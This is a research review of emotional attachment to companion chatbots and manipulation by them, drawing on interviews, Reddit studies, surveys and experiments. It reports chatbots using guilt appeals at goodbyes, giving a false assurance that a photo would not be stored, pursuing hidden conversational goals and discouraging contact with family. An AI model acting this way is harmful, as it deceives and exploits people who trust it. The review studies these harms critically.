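# Emotional attachment to chatbots and manipulation by them: evidence from real use

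## What attachment and manipulation mean, and how they are measured

Some people who talk regularly with a chatbot come to treat it as a friend, a partner or a confidant, and some of them grieve when it changes or disappears. Researchers study these bonds together with the risk that a chatbot will pressure or mislead someone who trusts it. Both subjects go back to ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s.

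The program ELIZA had no knowledge of the world. It scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). Any sentence of the form "I am X" could become "How long have you been X". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly hands the patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

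Users confided in ELIZA anyway. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked. Later writers called this the ELIZA effect, meaning that people read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program has.

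The secretary's story is weak evidence of attachment. She had typed only a few lines, and wanting privacy is different from wanting the program's company. DOCTOR's users were also told to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of the confiding may have been acting. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, add that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of ELIZA's famous sample dialogue, which itself exists in several edited versions. Still, one anecdote is enough to show that a person can want to confide in a program despite knowing that it is simple.

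Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost anything. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could soon tell when they were talking to a scripted program, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user's history over long conversations. An anthropomorphic chatbot speaks as if it were a person. It calls itself "I" and may claim to have feelings or mention a bad day of its own. Many can store facts from earlier conversations and bring up last week's job interview, and a constant name and temperament make the chatbot the same character each time.

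Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes their replies as empathetic and an assistant's as neutral, and says companion apps are meant to create a lasting bond that isn't tied to a particular task. De Freitas gives figures of 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are meant for many tasks, including writing, coding and looking things up. Some people deliberately steer an assistant into a relationship, so the two categories overlap in practice.

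### Attachment, reliance and overreliance

Attachment theory began with the psychologist John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult couples and pets. An attached person seeks closeness to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress (psychologists call this a safe haven) and suffers when separated from them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares this suffering to bereavement. De Freitas adds a fourth marker, the secure base, meaning that the bond gives a person the confidence to do other things. He argues that users of companion apps show all four, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. Other researchers dispute whether either "attachment" or "addiction" is the right word.

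*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) notes that studies of adults commonly measure attachment by two traits, anxiety and avoidance, which describe how someone tends to behave in close relationships generally. A person can score high on attachment anxiety and feel nothing for any chatbot, so a study of the bond with a chatbot has to ask about it directly, such as whether the user goes to the chatbot when upset or would mourn losing it.

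How often someone uses a chatbot is a poor substitute for such questions, because a person may spend three hours a day on interactive stories and still happily switch to a rival app. Heavy use is also not harmful in itself. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites scholars who warn against calling heavy use addiction unless it causes distress or interferes with ordinary life.

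Researchers also borrow the idea of a parasocial bond, the one-sided tie that a fan has with a celebrity who does not know the fan exists. The comparison fits only partly, because although no person returns the user's attachment, the chatbot replies to what the user writes, at any hour and usually with approval. It can also appear to need something. De Freitas thinks this matters a good deal, because people have an urge to comfort anyone who seems distressed as well as to seek comfort themselves. A user might therefore keep a conversation going out of something like pity, which researchers would miss if they asked only about seeking comfort.

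Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or for help in managing one's feelings. Nguyen and colleagues do not regard it as a problem in itself, but call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement, for instance when someone leaves important decisions to the chatbot. With a tool that gives factual advice, overreliance is fairly easy to define as accepting advice that is wrong. Overreliance on comfort is harder to define because comfort can't be checked for correctness in the same way, and nobody can say how many consoling messages are too many.

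Nguyen and colleagues also keep harm out of their definition of overreliance. They define it by how a person uses the chatbot, and use "relational harm" for what happens to the person as a result. If researchers counted only harmful cases as overreliance, they would always find it harmful and learn nothing from the result.

### Manipulation and the question of intent

Manipulation is influence that works by pressure, deception or exploiting a weakness, instead of by giving reasons. This definition lists three methods because *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) finds that each definition based on a single idea leaves out obvious cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes guilt trips, because the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants, and defining it as trickery excludes nagging. A list covers these cases but does not explain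 what they have in common.

For chatbots, a definition of manipulation that includes open influence seems worth its drawbacks, because researchers have found companion apps openly using guilt appeals when users say goodbye. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead treats covertness as a likely requirement, on the grounds that someone who notices an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But coercion takes away a person's acceptable options, whereas someone who sees and resents a guilt trip can still leave.

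Whether manipulation requires intent is a harder dispute, and software makes it pressing. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that even a person needs no conscious plan to manipulate, and that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests variations of an app and keeps whichever ones hold users longest. It could arrive at the same trick a manipulative person would use, without anyone having chosen it. One could conclude either that manipulation doesn't require intent or that the algorithm's trick isn't manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers therefore use "manipulation" in a looser sense, while others blame carelessness, including that of designers who did too little to prevent such tricks.

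Carroll and colleagues try to make intent testable. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, which implies nothing about an inner life. They admit that nobody agrees on how to detect such planning, but they are uneasy about dropping intent altogether, because a system that produced one manipulative message by chance would then count as a manipulator.

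A behavioural definition avoids much of this problem. Researchers specify which kinds of message count as manipulative and measure how often a chatbot sends them. Because the rate covers many conversations, a single chance message has little effect on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. Its written definition still includes the word "deliberately", but researchers can count manipulative cues without judging what the model intended.

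Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect on people separately, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a question of policy, finance or health with a model told to push one side using manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a control group read information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative messages is not a reliable way to measure harm. Because the control group had no conversation, the difference between it and the groups that talked to a model also includes the effect of honest argument, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy.

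A message could count as manipulative in a study and still be legal under the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Even with a good behavioural definition, it is hard to classify a single message. Suppose a woman tells her companion app that she has quarrelled with her sister, and it replies, "That sounds awful. You always have me." Most people would call this kind. The next evening she writes that she is about to ring her sister and make up, and the app replies, "She'll only hurt you again. You always have me." The same closing sentence now gives her a reason not to ring. A classifier (a program, usually a language model with instructions, that labels messages by type) needs the surrounding conversation to tell the two apart. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about repetition, since one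 supportive reply may be fine but a long run of replies that encourage withdrawal from other people is not. Most safety tests, however, score replies one at a time.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know comes from users' own accounts, online forums and company logs, which each provide different information. Two newer sources are donated chats, which are conversation histories that users choose to share with researchers, and simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the human side of a conversation.

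| Evidence | What it observes | Who is missing | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and forum posts | How users describe the bond | People who do not volunteer or post | No |
| Surveys | How common a use or feeling is, and what accompanies it | People who do not answer | Seldom; repeated surveys help with the order of events |
| Company logs | What people type into one product | Users of other products; everyone's life offline | Not without a randomised change to the product |
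| Donated chats | Whole conversations, sometimes with a survey of the same person | People unwilling to share | No |
| App changes and shutdowns | Reactions before and after a sudden loss | Users who leave silently | Partly, since users did not choose the timing |
| Court and clinical cases | The course of a severe case in detail | Users who came to no harm | Rarely; other causes are hard to exclude |
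| Audits of apps | What an app sends in a set situation | Often all ordinary users, if researchers play the part | For the app's behaviour, not its effects |
| Randomised trials | Differences between groups given different chatbots or none | People who would not enrol | Yes, for the outcomes and period measured |
| Tests with simulated users | What a chatbot does under controlled conditions | Every real user | For the chatbot's behaviour only |

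The "missing" column is about selection bias, which arises when the people in a study differ from those outside it in ways that affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues' sample shrank at several stages. An earlier team had surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. Of those, 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130 donors with full transcripts, and 110 remained after the researchers excluded transcripts that were pure storytelling. The 130 donors resembled the survey sample demographically, which is reassuring about age and gender, but people with the most painful or embarrassing conversations may still have withheld them.

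Self-reports, meaning what people say about themselves, are less reliable because people misremember and want to look good. When used to measure manipulation, they also miss any influence that people didn't notice. Carroll and colleagues warn that users may misunderstand how a system works, and that merely asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

Random assignment lets chance decide who gets which chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the chatbot. Without random assignment, a link between companion apps and loneliness could mean that the apps make people lonely or that lonely people seek out the apps. But a randomized trial only compares a chatbot with whatever the other groups received. De Freitas points out that one four-week trial had no group without AI, a limitation also discussed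 in the trial's own paper. That trial can show whether one chatbot did better or worse than another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

Simulated users are the easiest to assign at random, and researchers can run thousands of them overnight without risk to anyone. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and that a simulated user can show this only to the extent that it behaves like a person.

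## How users describe their bonds: interviews and forum posts

Replika users gave researchers some of the earliest detailed accounts of a bond with a modern chatbot. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with their Replika. They used social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually revealing more of themselves. The interviewees typically started out of curiosity and kept the talk superficial at first. As they came to trust the chatbot, they told it more and the relationship became more emotional. One said they would never have made it through without Replika, according to SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked.

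Two recent studies cover people who fell in love with chatbots built on large language models. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 adults living in Asia, Europe and North America. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when their romances began. Twelve of them then picked out screenshots of important moments from their chats, such as the conversation in which the relationship started.

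Both teams recruited volunteers through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and approached people who had already spoken publicly about their relationships. Such people are probably more committed than the average user and more willing to talk. In the study by Ma, He and colleagues, the chatbots' replies also had some influence on who took part. Some candidates asked their AI partner whether they should participate, and several of them then declined. Two who did participate said their partner had encouraged them.

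### How a bond forms

Only one of the 17 people in Ma, He and colleagues' study had set out to date an AI. The others started out of curiosity about the technology or because they had seen other people's chats on social media. One woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then talked about her unhappy marriage and ended up in a romance with it. Another wanted help with research for a legal case. Tait (2026), *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a married woman who had used a chatbot to work out the calories in her dogs' food.

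*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. In 10.2 per cent of the posts, the writer described a relationship that had begun unplanned, usually during practical work, and in 6.5 per cent the writer had deliberately looked for one. The remaining five-sixths did not say how the relationship began. Writers may report more unplanned relationships partly because of how they like to present themselves. Members' introductions follow a recognisable script in which they stress that they never went looking for an AI companion, and starting such a relationship by accident is less embarrassing than looking for one.

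Chen and Hiniker's younger interviewees more often described a need. They had been lonely at university, frightened of an exam or unhappy at home, and some wanted to try out a sexual or romantic fantasy. These accounts are compatible with the stories about curiosity, since a lonely person can also be curious, and people may recognise the need only afterwards.

In most accounts, users next began to share personal details, and the chatbot often did too. One man began by asking his companion about herself and her mind, then told her his first name, his age and the country he lived in. All 17 people interviewed by Ma, He and colleagues became more open as they grew closer to the chatbot. Many compared it favourably with people because people gossip. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a Brazilian man who had confided in a girlfriend. She told a friend, and soon his whole circle knew. He thought his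 secrets mattered less to a large company than to people who knew him.

Sometimes the chatbot encouraged the disclosure. A woman who wanted to send ChatGPT a photograph of herself said she was worried about privacy. It replied that it would not store the picture, and she sent it. But the company decides what to store, so ChatGPT could not guarantee this. Another user's chatbot told him not to upload his real face.

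Users describe feeling understood. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that her companion "never gets tired of trying to understand me", which she did not expect of people. The way a chatbot writes can add to this feeling. Arelí Rocha, a media scholar quoted in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, found that Replika tends to pick up users' slang, sentence structure and even typos, which makes it seem more real to them.

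Over time, the conversations become routine. One student texted her companion every night after studying, and stopped playing video games and calling friends. Another user went from chatting about two hours a day to chatting from when she woke until she fell asleep. A third told his companion what he ate for breakfast, and it reminded him to wear sunscreen.

Some users formalized these relationships. One woman held a wedding and ordered custom rings that her AI partner had picked, which she avoids wearing when her husband is at home. Sometimes the user pushes for romance. An 18-year-old declared her love to DeepSeek, a general-purpose assistant, for three or four days while it told her to love someone in the real world. She told it that the refusals were hurting her, and it eventually agreed to be her partner.

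Few of the bonds developed smoothly. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven went back. One of them said that life without her companion "feels like taking drugs", by which she seems to have meant withdrawal. Others drifted away when their exams ended or they began to see more of their friends. Interviewees also described losing a companion to an update or a technical fault.

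The stages appear in such a neat order partly because of how the researchers studied them. Ma, He and colleagues took a three-stage model from research on human couples (exploration, intimacy, dissolution), explained it to their interviewees and asked them to imagine any stage they had not reached. Skjuve and colleagues likewise began with a theory in which disclosure brings people closer. The samples also leave out everyone who tried a chatbot, found it dull and stopped. The stages therefore describe how a bond developed in people who formed one, and can't be used to predict what will happen to a new user.

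### Feeling cared for by something that does not care

Most of these users know that the chatbot is not a person. "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him," one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of ChatGPT and Replika users, uses the term "bounded personhood" for forming a deep attachment to a chatbot while denying that it has real human qualities.

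The two things can both be true because one is a belief about the chatbot and the other is an effect on the user. Someone who gets a patient, specific reply after a bad day may feel calmer whatever they believe about its source. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist whom Tait interviewed, says the sense of being seen happens entirely "on the human side".

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. They argue that users feel their relationship with a companion app is mutual because the app combines three features: it answers what the user has just written, it keeps a history that the two seem to share, and it has a stable character with apparent preferences and feelings. A character in a novel has a personality but can't reply, and ELIZA could reply but normally kept no long-term history. The argument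 is plausible, but the researchers built it from users' accounts and did not test it by removing one feature at a time.

Some users like chatbots partly because nobody is there. They can't bore or burden a chatbot, and it won't think less of them. A student in Chen and Hiniker's study said she could get her "socialization for the day" without feeling that she had bothered anybody. One forum member regularly questions her companion about his code and how he produces his answers, and says this openness strengthened her feelings. If so, telling people that they are talking to a machine may do little to weaken the bond. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees found such reminders painful when they came mid-conversation, but his relationship lasted at least six months before it ended.

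Users can also lose sight of the fact that their companion isn't a real person when they are distressed. One interviewee began to think of his companion as a real person when he was depressed. Another was cycling home in tears when he heard a noise, and stopped to look around in case his companion had come into the real world to find him. Four of the 16 interviewees had either wondered whether the relationship could continue beyond the computer, in this life or after death, or firmly believed that it would.

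Forum posts may underrepresent such beliefs. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they think it derails the forum. Members who believe their companion is alive have to keep quiet about it or post elsewhere, so the forum's members may look more uniformly clear-headed than they are.

### Feeling responsible for the chatbot

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, read 582 Reddit posts about mental health written by Replika users between 2017 and 2021. Some users who had become emotionally dependent felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. This fits De Freitas's argument that people attach to a companion partly through the urge to give care.

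More recent users describe the same feeling. The woman with the custom rings had posted intimate conversations online without asking her AI partner. She deleted the posts, confessed to him in tears and felt relieved when he told her she was not in trouble. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Another reported that a character acted upset whenever they said they would be away for a while. People are used to taking signs of distress seriously, and they may feel guilty before they can remind themselves that the character is software.

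Concern for a chatbot can be fairly harmless, as when a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI worried about forcing her companion into a romance it might not want. Her worry resembles ordinary good manners. The teenager's guilt is more troubling because it hindered a relationship with a classmate.

Many users feel no such duty. One young man told Chen and Hiniker that he did most of the talking and never really asked how his companion felt. The student who was glad not to have bothered anybody also said that, after so much one-sided comfort, she now found it hard to console other people. Some users like companion apps because they don't have to give anything back, while others keep using them because the companion seems to need them. Laestadius and colleagues selected posts that already concerned mental health, so they can't say which experience is more common.

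### What the counts of posts mean

The largest study of posts here is *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to label 22,374 posts and comments from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, dating from October 2022 to March 2025. The model found emotional attachment in 4,432 of them, or 19.81 per cent. This is a share of posts and comments, so it doesn't measure how common attachment is among users.

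The label covered people as different as a user who cried when a character in a story about infidelity insulted them, a student who was failing school because of the app, and someone mourning characters that their creator had deleted. Only the last was clearly attached to a particular chatbot.

The model also labelled 74 posts in a set of 400 as having emotional outcomes, more than twice the 33 that the researchers found. Agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, whereas the researchers had reached 0.69 among themselves on a different set of posts. If the model overcounted attachment at the same rate throughout the collection, the true share would be nearer 9 per cent than 20. This correction is rough, and the overcounting could be worse in the other posts, because the researchers had used these 400 to improve the model's instructions.

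Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They classified the posts with two language models, which agreed only moderately (an average correlation of about 0.52 for questions with a single answer). Their main model classified 25.4 per cent of posts as reporting a clear net benefit from the relationship, 3.0 per cent as reporting a net harm, and 9.5 per cent as acknowledging emotional dependency. These are shares of popular posts in a forum that exists to support such relationships. A member whose life got worse may have left, or may have written a post that few people voted for. Writers of cheerful posts may also have suffered harm that they didn't mention.

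The study of teenagers has the opposite slant, towards problems. Namvarpour and colleagues searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to classify whether each remaining writer was likely to be between 13 and 17, from clues such as mentions of exams or parents. Its labels matched the study's reference labels on about 91 per cent of 1,000 test posts, but nobody verified anyone's age. The final 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, show in detail what can go wrong. Because the researchers searched for problems, the quotations can't show how many teenagers have them. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* had earlier found teenagers describing compulsive use of Character.AI, which began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November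 2025.

None of these shares can replace a survey, because nobody knows how many users never post. The posts are more useful for learning what these bonds mean to users and for finding experiences, such as guilt towards a chatbot, that researchers might not have thought to ask about.

### Suspicion and defence

Some users wonder about their chatbot's motives. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study could not decide whether her companion genuinely liked her or was "just being programmed and designed to do so", and for a time she barely spoke to it.

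More often, users distrust the company but not the companion. Seven of Ma, He and colleagues' 17 interviewees worried about how platforms monitored them or used their data. One felt deceived when she discovered a hard-to-find setting that stopped ChatGPT from training on her chats. Most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees also blamed the company or regulators when a companion turned cold after a safety change. This distinction may protect the bond, since users credit the companion for its warmth and blame the company for anything unwelcome, although the company's choices shape both. A company can also profit from attachment without sending deceptive messages. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

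For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. Day had conversational goals that participants did not initially know about. Some felt "pushed" when Day persistently asked about their feelings. When it said it was bored and wanted another topic, participants thought it was deliberately taking over. At the end, the researchers showed participants Day's goal for each conversation and the profile it had built of them. Some felt empowered by this, and others were disenchanted. The participants were chatting for a study and had not chosen Day as a partner, so an attached user might react quite differently.

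Many users reject the idea that anyone is exploiting them. One forum member wrote that he was a grown man, retired and having a blast. Another said that she had a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job and loved her AI anyway. A third said that her companion had helped her more than any therapist and would never abuse her, cheat on her or take her money.

Some users describe specific benefits. A user with borderline personality disorder, who constantly looks for hidden hostility in other people, said that talking to a companion called Solin eased this habit and left energy for human friends. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, talks to his companions for about 20 minutes during a meltdown and then rejoins his family.

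These users know best whether a conversation comforted them, but they have some reason to play down the drawbacks. Strangers insult them for having an AI partner, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed 28.5 per cent of the forum's posts as seeking the community's validation. Users are also less reliable about what caused changes in their lives. One interviewee stopped taking anxiety medication and left therapy after his companion suggested other ways of coping. He reported that his anxiety had improved, but the study included no clinical assessment to check this against. Another said that a summer of pep talks from her companion gave her the confidence to make friends when she started college. The pep talks may well have helped, but many people make new friends when they start college, and she can't know how she would have managed without the chatbot.

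## How common these bonds are and how users fare: surveys

Estimates of how many adults turn to chatbots for company or comfort range from 4 to 33 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how researchers word the question. The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Four per cent said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10 per cent said they used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support.

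The highest figure comes from Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the UK census, before a four-week trial of chatbot conversations. In the past year, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Of everyone who had used AI in these ways, 68 per cent had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship.

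The British figure may be higher because the question combines three activities, and "social interaction" could include small talk. People who sign up for a month of conversations with a chatbot are also probably keener on AI than the general population, even if their demographics match the census. The time period can't explain the gap, because Pew asked about any use at all and Kirk and colleagues asked only about the past year.

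A broad question produces a high figure in the United States too. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 per cent of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Elon describes these people as, among other things, seeking advice on important life issues and rehearsing situations they might face. About a third of them, or roughly 9 per cent of US adults online, consider the AI a friend.

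None of these figures counts how many people are attached to a chatbot. The 8 per cent of British adults with a weekly habit are probably more relevant than the 33 per cent, many of whom may have tried it once or twice, but even weekly use doesn't establish a bond.

The figures for teenagers look even harder to reconcile. In a survey from autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 per cent for casual conversation. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. A few months earlier, the non-profit Common Sense Media had surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages. De Freitas cites its findings that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month and 13 per cent used one daily.

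However, 12 per cent of the teenagers Common Sense Media surveyed used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's survey, so the two organisations' results roughly agree when they ask about the same thing. The 72 per cent is the share who had ever tried an AI companion, and most of them gave other reasons for using one. A third of the teenagers had at some point chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, which is better evidence of possible reliance than having tried one.

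Common Sense Media has since surveyed younger children. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), an article from the US broadcaster NPR. Since many children use chatbots for homework, this figure doesn't show how many have an AI companion.

The largest survey outside the United States, by the polling company Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did. Medium was the most common rating in most countries, so many young people who say they have a companion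 don't seem especially devoted to it.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

The wording of a question matters just as much within a single group of users. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, first titled *The Rise of AI Companions*), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. When participants had to pick one main reason for using it, 11.8 per cent chose companionship, but 51.0 per cent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 participants who also provided chat histories, totalling 464,687 messages, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

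The 11.8 per cent is probably too low, because someone who mainly wants entertainment can still be fond of a character. The 92.9 per cent is a very generous count, because one conversation is enough to qualify and 68.0 per cent of the donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. A classifier can't easily tell role-play written for fun from real romantic attachment.

The paper also reports 47.8 per cent for participants who had not chosen companionship as their main use. The two percentages can't both be right if they count the same thing, because only about 133 of the 1,131 participants had chosen companionship, too few to raise the overall figure to 92.9 per cent.

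Zhang and colleagues then compared these measures with well-being, measured by six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used the app mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used it equally intensively. The plausible range for this difference is 0.25 to 0.70, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being.

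More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. But the researchers' measure of intensity includes not only time but also whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots, and cheerful or confident people may score higher on that for reasons unrelated to the app. In the analysis based on chat histories, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

More intensive use was associated with higher well-being, except among people who came mainly for companionship. The coefficient for intensity was 0.30, and the extra term for companionship users was −0.31, so heavy companionship users had about the same well-being as light ones.

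The pattern was worse for confiding in the chatbot. For most users, being more willing to disclose personal matters went with very slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08). For companionship users the coefficient was 0.38 lower, so the more open ones reported lower well-being. Neither this result nor the one for intensity appeared clearly when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, so both depend heavily on the about 133 people who chose companionship as their main use.

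The chats suggest that the most open users were unhappier partly because they came to the chatbot in distress. People in distress would probably report low well-being whoever they confided in. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8 per cent involved emotional distress and 18.0 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent.

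Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer close contacts offline were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and that they disclosed more to it. Single people were slightly less likely to use it for companionship, which doesn't fit the idea that companion chatbots mostly replace a missing partner.

The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was no smaller among people with few friends, as would be expected if a companion made up for missing friends. A statistical comparison favoured there being no such effect by a factor of about 6.6. The gap was 0.22 in a model that included network size but left out intensity, so part of the original 0.48 may reflect how many friends people had.

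People with large offline networks tended to have higher well-being, but this link was weaker among those who used chatbots intensively. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The same result also means that intensive use had its strongest positive link with well-being among people with the fewest friends, as one would expect if isolated people gained the most from it. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

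### The same kind of user a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Most of the other 62.9 per cent dropped out because the researchers could not contact them. The researchers had recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 59.5 per cent of the original participants were no longer active there.

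The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being and were more often single. This partly explains why average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first round to 4.41 in the second. To adjust for who returned, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which accounts for each person's estimated chance of returning. They acknowledge that it can't remove bias from factors they didn't observe.

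Of the 439 people, 108 had quit, and the researchers scored these people's chatbot use as zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. A zero makes sense for time spent, but less so for self-disclosure. The questionnaire measured that on a scale from 1 to 7 by asking how easy people found it to open up to a chatbot, and someone who has quit may still find it easy. The main results were similar when the researchers left out the people who had quit, so the zeros do not seem to have produced those results.

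People who used chatbots more intensively in the first round were more likely to still be using them a year later, and they also used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This increase fits users' accounts of bonds that began with curiosity or practical tasks.

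The researchers propose that companions reduce well-being by taking up time people would otherwise spend with others. In the second round, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations implies that someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average would score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route.

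The timing is a bigger problem than the size. Chatbot use in the first round had no direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for people's starting well-being and their later use. The proposed path relies on chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being, all measured at the same time in the second round. The researchers hadn't asked about in-person contact in the first round, so they can't say whether it had fallen. If someone became depressed in the spring, stopped seeing friends and talked to a chatbot more, their answers would also fit the proposed path.

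Zhang and colleagues tried to check this by simulating how much people used chatbots at points between the two surveys. The link between use and lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the simulated use came closer to the first-round answers. They built the simulated values from the same two sets of answers plus random noise, so the results aren't evidence of what happened during the year.

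### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a companion, but its researchers said they couldn't tell which had led to the other. Repeated surveys can help if they measure both loneliness and chatbot use every time. Researchers can check whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in May. They can also check whether, among people with equal use in January, the lonelier ones used chatbots more in May, since both can be true.

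Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers ran four surveys over 12 months and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all of them. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26 and 30 per cent reported some social use in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

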